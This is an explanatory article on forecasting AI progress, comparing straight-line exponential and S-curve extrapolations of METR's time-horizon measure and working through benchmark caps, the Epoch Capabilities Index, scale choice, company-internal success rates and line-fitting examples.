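# Straight lines and S-curves in forecasting AI progress

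## What straight lines and S-curves claim about AI progress

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extrapolate from past trends. The forecaster measures how capable AI systems have been over several years, draws a line through the measurements and extends it. This requires a measure of capability and some reason to think the past pace will last, but no theory of why AI improves. Critics argue that every such trend eventually flattens, and that a forecaster who extends the line too far will predict capabilities that never arrive.

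The most debated line comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed skilled professionals on most of them, and ran AI systems on the same set. They then calculated each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Over that period, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

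People continue this chart in two ways. Kwa and colleagues extended the straight line to a time horizon of 167 hours, a month of human working time, with a central estimate of mid-2029. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Their curve is steepest on June 6, 2025, after which each month would add fewer hours than the month before. They also said that the data alone cannot rule out either curve.

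### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage in every period. It then also takes a constant time to double, and forecasters usually state the pace of growth as this doubling time. In symbols:

h(t) = h0 · 2^(t/d)

Here h(t) is the time horizon at time t, h0 is the time horizon when t is zero, and d is the doubling time. Each time t increases by d, the exponent rises by one and h doubles. The table shows an imaginary family of AI systems whose time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months.

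| Doublings | Months passed | Time horizon (hours) | Hours added by the latest doubling | Base-2 logarithm of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 21 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 28 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 35 | 32 | 16 | 5 |
| 6 | 42 | 64 | 32 | 6 |
| 7 | 49 | 128 | 64 | 7 |
| 8 | 56 | 256 | 128 | 8 |

The hours added keep doubling, which makes such a trend hard to read on an ordinary chart. If a chart 20 centimetres tall had o3's 110 minutes at the top, GPT-2's 2 seconds would sit 0.06 millimetres above the bottom, and most of the models in between would lie in a smear along the axis. A logarithmic scale solves this by giving equal distances to equal ratios, so that the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 128 to 256. The last column of the table gives the height of each point on such a scale, and it climbs by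 exactly one per doubling. Taking logarithms of the formula gives the same result:

log2 h(t) = log2 h0 + t/d

This is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. A straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore means exponential growth, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

The real figures can serve as a check. The increase from GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes is a factor of 3,300, or about 11.7 doublings. The two models came out 2,253 days apart, which makes 193 days per doubling. Kwa and colleagues report a longer doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240, because they fitted their line to all the leading models and o3 lies above it.

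### The S-curve

An S-curve starts out almost exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Its standard form is the logistic curve, also called the sigmoid:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start, e is the constant 2.718..., and t0 is the inflection point, when the curve stops steepening. At t0 the exponent is zero and the denominator is 2, so a logistic curve always reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling.

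Long before t0, the term e^(−r(t − t0)) is very large, and the 1 beside it hardly matters. Dropping the 1 leaves

h(t) ≈ K · e^(r(t − t0))

which is plain exponential growth with a doubling time of 0.693/r. (For a doubling time of seven months, r is about 0.1 per month.) Give the imaginary system from the table a ceiling of 64 hours and the same early growth, and after seven months it stands at 1.9 hours where the exponential gives 2. After 21 months the figures are 7.1 and 8. After 42 months they are 32 and 64, and by month 63 the S-curve has crept up to 57 hours while the exponential has reached 512.

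The slowdown begins well before the inflection point. A logistic curve grows at the rate r(1 − h/K), where r is the early growth rate, h is the current level and K is the ceiling. It has therefore lost a tenth of its early growth rate when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and half when it reaches half. On a logarithmic chart, the line bends gradually, but real measurements are too rough to reveal a bend of a few percent. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as 5 to 66 hours, which is too wide to distinguish 7.1 from 8.

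The second obstacle is that early data can determine the growth rate while barely constraining the ceiling, and better measurements of the early years would do little to help. In the approximate formula, K and t0 appear only in the combination K · e^(−r·t0), so doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve unchanged. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits an exponential partly because, with only the left side of a logistic curve, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. METR's other reason is that it had seen no sign of growth slowing.

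### Why every exponential ends, and why that settles little

Critics often say that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. This is correct for any physical process. A quantity that doubles every seven months goes through thirty doublings in seventeen and a half years, which multiplies it by about a billion. Nothing that consumes electricity, chips or money can grow that fast for long, because the supply of each is limited.

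(The time horizon itself is an odd case. It is a measure of difficulty, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a sufficiently general AI could in principle have an infinite one, if no task were long enough to push its success rate below half. The physical limits apply to what goes into building and running the systems.)

An epidemic shows how a limit turns exponential growth into an S-curve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses it as the classic case, in which total infections rise slowly at first, then exponentially, then slowly again as the disease runs out of people to infect. Suppose that ten people in a town of 10,000 catch a disease, that nobody recovers or takes precautions, and that infections at first double every three days. Each infected person exposes others at a steady rate, but only people who are still healthy can catch the disease. The growth rate is therefore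 r multiplied by the healthy share of the town, which is the logistic rule r(1 − h/K) with the population as K.

On day 15 the exponential formula gives 320 cases and the logistic one 310, so a health officer could not tell from the case count which curve the outbreak was following. On day 30 they give 10,240 and about 5,060. On day 45 the exponential formula gives more than 300,000 cases in a town of 10,000, while the logistic one gives about 9,700. In real epidemics, people recover, gain immunity and stay at home, and the disease usually stops short of infecting everyone. But the officer in this example has a great advantage over anyone who forecasts AI, because the census gave the ceiling before anyone fell ill.

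Nobody has a census for AI, so applying the slogan to a forecast requires estimates of when the slowdown comes and at what level. In the earlier example, the system starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. On a pure exponential, it reaches a working month of 167 hours in about 52 months. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 hours, it gets there about five days later. With a ceiling of 334 hours, twice the target, the delay is seven months, and with a ceiling of 64 hours the system never gets there. A forecaster interested in the working month could ignore the first ceiling, would adjust for the second, and would be badly wrong only under the third. So the fact that a trend must end is weak evidence against a forecast a few doublings ahead, unless the critic can also give some reason to put the ceiling near the target. Astral Codex Ten makes the same complaint about timing, that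 a trend need not flatten just when somebody is looking at the chart.

### Three possible futures

From any given date a trend can continue at its present pace, bend (its growth rate falls and stays lower) or accelerate.

People who build such charts usually assume the trend will continue, though they tend to hold that assumption loosely. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in an article carried by The Indian Express that nobody at METR had expected so straight a line and that she didn't know how long it would last. Astral Codex Ten bases the assumption on the Lindy rule, which gives a process whose mechanism is unknown even odds of lasting as long again as it already has. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* criticizes the method but concedes that extending a long-steady line by another year or two often works. Its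 objection is that nobody knows what a given height on the line means in practice, such as how high it must go before an AI becomes dangerous.

Those who expect growth to slow usually point to a source of growth that is running out. Ge and colleagues suggest that the chart combines two S-curves. In their account, gains from larger models and more data flattened just as companies began training models to reason step by step, and this second technology kept the total rising. Without another similar breakthrough, growth would level off. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

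A trend line can also bend without leading to a ceiling, continuing straight but less steeply. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

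The bend had not appeared by late 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time for tasks with checkable answers at about 3.6 months, the same tenfold a year. The update also included tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did worse. AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam goes much further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the tasks AI completes reliably in real work are far shorter than the chart suggests and are lengthening more slowly.

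The case for acceleration rests mainly on a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites several people who take seriously the prospect of this happening soon, including the researchers Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Much of the alarm followed a METR investigation inside Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI itself. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, Mother Jones reports, so outsiders have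 to rely on METR's judgment for much of this.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* used public data and found acceleration on three measures, but all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of these updates but still puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

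Acceleration can mean a single change to a steeper straight line, as when the doubling time fell from seven months to about four. It can also mean a superexponential trend, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking and the line curves upward even on a logarithmic chart. The second claim is far stronger. If the first doubling took seven months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 70 months. No real process can do that, so a superexponential trend must end even sooner than an exponential one. The three futures can therefore follow one another, and a person can consistently expect the line to steepen through 2027 and flatten some years later.

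Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who regard AI as a normal technology watch market indicators, and quotes a critic who replies with exponential charts of AI capability. Many economic trends have been steady for far longer than the AI trend, such as growth of about 2% a year in American income per person. This raises a second question, whether someone who extends the AI line must expect those economic trends to break. If so, every argument that the economy will stay steady is also an argument against the AI forecast. If not, both lines could stay straight for years.

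## Choosing a measure to extrapolate

A forecaster has to decide what to measure before extending a line. One option is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to different AI systems. Benchmark scores are plentiful and easy to compare, but they are poorly suited to extrapolation because no system can score more than 100%.

### Why capped scores flatten

Suppose a family of AI systems improves at a perfectly steady pace, so that its odds of answering a typical question correctly triple every year. (Odds compare successes with failures, so odds of 3 to 1 mean a score of 75%.)

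| Year | Odds of a correct answer | Score | Percentage points gained that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 81 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 1 to 27 | 4% | 2 |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 6 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 15 |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25 |
| 5 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 |
| 6 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 |
| 7 | 27 to 1 | 96% | 6 |
| 8 | 81 to 1 | 99% | 2 |

The score traces an S-curve, although the systems improved just as fast in the last year as in the first. If their improvement had sped up, the score would have reached the top sooner and flattened more abruptly. Any score that starts near zero and ends near 100% has to steepen and then flatten, so flattening near the top isn't evidence that AI progress is slowing. A score that stalls at 60% is more interesting, because the 100% cap can't explain it.

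Kwa and colleagues also note that models approach the maximum score on benchmarks ever more quickly, and that benchmark designers often remove questions current models can answer, which guarantees a low starting score and distorts any comparison with people. They add that separate benchmarks lack a common scale for comparing GPT-2 with a model released six years later. Forecasters therefore look for a measure with no upper limit, and most use either METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

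### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a software developer between one and thirty seconds, for example picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems, all rated at a fixed eight hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56. Software scores every task.

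The next step is to time people on the tasks. METR's professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and they made more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so attempts of 30 minutes and two hours average one hour. This mean suits quantities that differ by multiples. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timings. On the longer tasks, the professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, so a 50% success rate for an AI system is not as poor as it sounds.

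Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times. An attempt counts as a success if it reaches a threshold that represents human performance. METR now has, for every system, a list of tasks with a human time and a success rate for each, and it fits this formula to the list:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and p is the probability that the system completes it. The fit gives h, the system's 50% time horizon, and β, which measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is σ(0), or one half. The function σ is the logistic curve again, but here it is a function of task length rather than calendar date, so using it does not commit METR to the view that progress follows an S-curve.

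Suppose a system completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall sixteenfold, from 4 to 1 on the short tasks to 1 to 4 on the long ones. Four hours is 15 minutes doubled four times, so the odds halve with each doubling. They are 4 to 1 at 15 minutes, 2 to 1 at 30 minutes and even at one hour, so the system's 50% time horizon is one hour. With base-2 logarithms, β is 0.693. For a two-hour task the bracket is log2 60 − log2 120 = −1, and σ(−0.693) is 1/3, or odds of 1 to 2, which matches another halving. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a slightly shorter horizon of about 50 minutes.

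Finally, METR plots each system's horizon against its release date. The individual points are uncertain, but their errors tend to run in the same direction. If the chosen tasks happen to be easy for AI systems given their length, every horizon comes out too long, and the whole line moves up without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any single point. The longest horizons are the least reliable, and METR warns that its task suite doesn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

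### Whose hours, and on what work

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make a small set of real fixes to METR's own software. The AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. So a "three-hour" task on METR's chart may take somebody who knows the code ten minutes. If the ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times is constant, it only delays the forecast. A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 16 to 29 months at a doubling time of seven months.

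The factor may not be constant, though. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, using estimates of how long each would take an engineer familiar with the code. The line was about twice as steep as the 2024 line for METR's own tasks. They suggest this may be because the estimates are too short, particularly for the easier problems. An error like that changes the line's slope, so the forecast is wrong by more each year.

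Real work is also messier than a benchmark. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the system is working, and found that AI systems did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length. But performance improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves, with no sign of a plateau. This is some reassurance about relying on the slope, but even the messier tasks were scored automatically, and much office work isn't.

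Outside software, there is often less data, and many benchmarks publish only an overall score. For these, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes a shortcut, which is to estimate how long the tasks take people and then find the value of h at which the formula predicts the system's score. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's. They can be badly wrong when a system's horizon is far from the typical length of the benchmark's tasks, as a fast-improving system's soon will be.

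### Success at 50% and at 80%

Critics often ask for a stricter standard than 50% success, because a worker who failed half the time would not keep the job. Kwa and colleagues also calculated 80% time horizons and found them four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. The imaginary system above has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, for which the formula gives a horizon of 36 seconds. Kwa and colleagues say their data do not let them measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

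In their data, the 80% and 50% horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 and 207 days respectively. As long as that holds, a stricter standard lowers the line without changing its slope, so higher reliability arrives after a fixed delay. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, the delay is 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months at the seven-month pace.

A 50% horizon is closer to a summary of a mix of tasks, some of which the system nearly always completes and some of which it nearly always fails, than to a 50% chance of success on each task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In 83% of the pairings of one system with one task, every attempt had the same outcome, compared with only about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Retrying after a failure therefore helps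 less than the percentage suggests, and users most need to know which tasks belong to which group.

### How the ECI joins many benchmarks together

Epoch AI avoids the cap in another way, by linking benchmarks of different difficulty. The technique comes from item-response theory, the branch of statistics that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. The ECI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

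score = σ(α · (C − D))

Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, and model A scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. Since σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(0) is 0.5, A is two units above the easy benchmark and level with the hard one. Model B scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which is σ(1), so B is one unit above A. The formula then predicts that B would score 95% on the easy benchmark, even if nobody has tested B on it. When models get close to the maximum score on one benchmark, a harder one can take over, so the scale has no top as long as people keep writing harder tests that overlap with the old ones.

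The joins between benchmarks are a weak point in the index. If newer tests concentrate on mathematics and programming, and newer models are strongest in those subjects, the index will rise faster for that reason alone. METR's suite also has a join, where Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between the very short tasks and the longer ones.

Unlike an hour, an ECI point has no meaning outside the index. The index's zero and the size of its unit are conventions, as they are on the Celsius scale. Nguyen and Fithian see this as a drawback that comes with combining so many benchmarks. Forecasters often convert points into hours, and Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a linear trend in ECI points is roughly equivalent to an exponential trend in hours.

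### Equal multiples of time are not equal gains

METR's formula uses the logarithm of human time, which amounts to assuming that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for an AI system by the same amount, whether the doubling is from 3 minutes to 6 or from 3 hours to 6. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve that could rise steeply in some places and gently in others, so long as longer tasks never became easier on average.

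The curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that band, a longer task is hardly any harder for an AI system. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. At a seven-month doubling time, going from 4 minutes to 15 looks like 13 months of progress, but Nguyen and Fithian estimate that it took only a small gain in ability.

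They tested the curve by fitting it to some groups of tasks and predicting results on the others. It predicted better than METR's straight line on all 12 scoring measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's original error bars. For the strongest systems the curve and the line nearly coincide, so the correction affects earlier points in the trend more than the latest ones.

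Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. The method doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so nothing in it forces the points into a line. They also plotted each system's underlying ability score without converting it into minutes, stretching the scores to fit METR's axis. The result was almost identical to METR's chart, and closer to it than their own corrected horizons were. METR's line may therefore represent some general ability well, with slightly misleading labels in minutes on part of the axis.

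The finding matters more for the future. METR's tasks run up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond that. If there is another range where difficulty barely rises, such as between a day and a week, a small improvement in the systems will greatly lengthen their time horizons, and forecasters will report an acceleration. A range where difficulty rises steeply would look like a slowdown.

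The time a task takes humans can also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. It works well for METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues also found a weak link across a broad range of paid work. Where the link is weak, a system's time horizon can grow enormously while its chance of completing any given task hardly changes.

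### Straight on which scale?

A more radical criticism is that benchmarks can only rank AI systems. If one system scores 60% and another 40%, the first is probably better, but we can't conclude that it is one and a half times as good, just as we couldn't for two pupils with those marks in mathematics. To say whether progress is steady or accelerating, a forecaster needs a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of the thing measured. A long history of physical theory and better thermometers produced such a scale for temperature, but there is none for intelligence in people or machines, and the relation between a test score and "real" ability could be almost any rising curve.

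This view also applies to the time horizon. The time people need may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case an exponential trend in hours could reflect only a linear rise in ability. It would also be odd to treat hours as a direct measure of ability, because the gain of about ten hours from o3 (110 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.6 (an estimated 12 hours) would then count as a far greater advance than everything from the first computers to o3.

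How much damage does this do to a forecast? Take a trend that doubles every seven months and measure it on three scales.

| Months | Time horizon (hours) | Number of doublings | Square root of the number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 21 | 8 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 28 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

All three scales rank the systems in the same order. The trend accelerates on the first, is straight on the second and slows on the third. A forecaster can straighten any trend that keeps rising by labelling each level of performance with the date on which AI first reached it. If benchmarks only rank systems, then whether a trend is straight or bent depends partly on the scale, and two people can disagree about the shape of the curve while agreeing about every measurement.

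Some claims about progress hold however the axis is rescaled. If the best systems stop improving, the line is flat on every scale. If one company takes seven months to get from a one-hour horizon to two hours and another takes four, the second was faster over that range on any scale. A ceiling also remains a ceiling. Someone who expects time horizons never to pass 64 hours could choose a scale that puts 64 hours infinitely far up, and the line might then stay straight for ever, but it would still never reach a working month. The default forecast does depend on the scale, because forecasters extend straight lines, and straight lines in hours, in doublings and in the square root of doublings give three different dates for the same target.

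The usual reply is that human time is an outside unit. The length of an hour doesn't depend on what AI systems do, and employers already pay for work by the hour. Nguyen and Fithian call this anchoring to an external scale the key idea of the time-horizon chart. The reply works for forecasts about hours. "AI systems will complete half of month-long software tasks by 2029" is either true or false, however the axis is labelled. But the reply does not show that ability itself grows exponentially, or that the next doubling will be as easy as the last. In the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, measurements showed that equal multiples were not equal gains. The logarithmic scale has produced a fairly straight line for six years, which is a reason to extend the line on that scale, but this is an empirical regularity and could fail.

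### Time horizons inside AI companies

The unit also has to mean the same thing at work as it does on the benchmark. Google and OpenAI have published success rates for tasks that their own staff give to AI agents (systems that carry out a job over many steps). Naam uses these figures to argue that AI performance on real work is falling further and further behind METR's chart. He calculates an 80% time horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Converting ECI scores into time horizons gives roughly six hours for Google, 41 times Naam's figure, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure.

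OpenAI's own numbers support part of this. The first two rows below give success rates for research tasks by estimated human time, from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The last two rows are a rough calculation that applies METR's formula to each group of tasks, using the geometric midpoint of its time range (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
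| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation reproduces Naam's 16 minutes, but it leaves out the upward adjustment, so the match is partly luck. The figure is also fragile because it extends the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, and at 37% it would have been under 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would have stayed between 2.1 and 2.3 hours.

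The two horizons also grew at very different rates. At 50%, the implied horizon rose 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's benchmark. At 80%, it hardly rose at all. Naam's claim of a widening gap concerns the 80% level, and the evidence for it would be much weaker at 50%. The choice of success rate did not affect the slope in METR's data, but it seems to matter a great deal in OpenAI's. One possible reason is that success on OpenAI's tasks depends less and less on their length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* lists similar contrasts between broader kinds of work, from 69% for communication to 43% for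 building research infrastructure. If agents fail short tasks because the request was vague or the kind of work is difficult for them, the 80% horizon will stay low however capable they become on long tasks.

OpenAI's measurements have their own weaknesses. According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, the analysis left out uncertain cases, and task lengths were estimates. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that edition needed at least one human intervention, so a task could count as a success even if the agent had help. OpenAI also warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. This could bias the results in either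 direction, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder problems of the same length.

The same September edition announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents were completing about a third of tasks lasting four to eight hours. Both statements can be true, because "able to" does not specify a success rate and the intern's tasks are well defined, but a reader who saw only the first would think the agents much more capable than a reader who saw only the second.

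For Google, Naam relies on a chart that covers only one period, so it cannot show a trend. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for that model, gives some support to Naam's argument. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that some parts of the work are being automated while humans remain involved.

Defenders of the benchmark can explain some of the gap. If the estimated times at OpenAI and Google are for insiders who know the code, METR's finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long would reduce the gap from 33 to 41 times to between 2 and 8. Naam allows for a tenfold difference, which leaves a factor of three or four. Messier work and vaguer instructions could plausibly account for the rest. Even if the gap can be explained, it still matters to a forecaster who cares about what happens in offices. If it stays at 33 to 41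 times, it amounts to just over five doublings, or a delay of about three years at a seven-month doubling time and about a year and a half at 3.6 months. If Naam is right that the gap is growing, the delay grows too, and the benchmark's slope is the wrong one to extend. Seven months of data from one company, collected with a method that changed along the way, are not enough to determine whether the gap is constant or growing.

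### A checklist for judging a measure

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions to ask about any measure like the time horizon. The list below adapts these questions and adds some that arise from the other problems above.

- Can the measure keep rising? If it has a cap, ignore any flattening near the top.
- Does its unit mean something outside AI, as an hour or a dollar does?
- Do the tasks resemble the work that the forecast is about, including the vague instructions?
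- Does the measure predict which tasks a system will complete? Human time does so for METR's software tasks, and much less well for video.
- Is a step of the same size equally hard at every level, or are there flat and steep stretches?
- Did the tasks, the scoring or the people being timed change partway along the line?
- Would the forecast change if the required success rate were 80% instead of 50%?

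## Fitting the line and reading off a date

After choosing a measure, a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of the measurements, converts its slope into a doubling time, and calculates how many doublings separate today's best system from the target. The hard part is deciding which measurements to fit, because that choice can move the forecast date by almost two years.

### Fitting a line to four models

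METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Four of those estimates are enough for an example.

| Model | Release date | Days since the first release | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 0 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 51 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 164 | 214 | 7.74 |
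| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 273 | 320 | 8.32 |

The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. Let x be the release date in days and y the logarithm of the time horizon, with averages x̄ (122 days) and ȳ (7.22). The slope of the line is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

The top sum is 370 and the bottom sum is 44,490, so b is 0.0083 doublings a day. The doubling time is 1/b, which is 120 days, or about four months. The line also gives a forecast for any later date. On November 20, 2026, which is day 634, the line reaches 11.48, and 2 to the power of 11.48 is about 2,850 minutes, or 48 hours.

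GPT-4, an older model released on March 14, 2023, has a METR estimate of 3.5 minutes. Adding this one point, for a total of five, lengthens the doubling time to 151 days and nearly halves the forecast for November 2026, to 26 hours. METR's figure that month was 27 hours, but the match is mostly luck, since METR had changed its tasks by then.

### From 27 hours to a work-year

With a doubling time d in hand, the time remaining is

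months to target = d · log2(target / current level)

Kinniment and colleagues put the longest 50% time horizon among public models at 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The table extrapolates from that figure to a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours), separately for METR's latest and original doubling times.

| Target | Multiple of 27 hours | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
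|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 6.2 | 2.6 | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
| Work-year | 74 | 6.2 | 22 months (October 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |

The two doubling times give dates nine months apart for the work-month and 21 months apart for the work-year, so an error in the slope shifts the date more for more distant targets. An error in the starting level shifts every date by the same amount. If the true horizon in November 2026 was 13.5 hours rather than 27, every target arrives one doubling later, which is 3.6 or seven months. The 27-hour figure is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the highest-scoring model, and the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

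The forecast is that AI will complete half of the year-long tasks of the kind METR sets, which are mostly in software. Checking it in 2028 would require a collection of such tasks and good estimates of how long they take people.

### How METR's doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was based on 170 tasks, of which only 14 took a person eight hours or more. For the January 2026 revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total to 228 and the number of long tasks to 31. It then calculated doubling times from several starting years.

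| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Work-year at the revised pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | March 2030 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | February 2029 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | May 2028 |

The last column again starts from 27 hours in November 2026. Its dates span 22 months, and the rows differ only in how far back the line begins. A perfectly straight trend would give the same doubling time in every row. METR's trend is closer to two lines, a shallow one up to about 2024 and a steep one since, and the seven-month figure is an average of both.

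The table also shows what a change of tasks can do. Between the two columns for 2023 onwards, the doubling time fell by a fifth. The two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their estimated horizons, while GPT-5 gained 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones tilts the line, although the AI systems themselves were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. (The first row barely moved partly because METR reused its old estimates for the models before 2023.)

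METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder tasks for the November update and arrived at 3.6 months.

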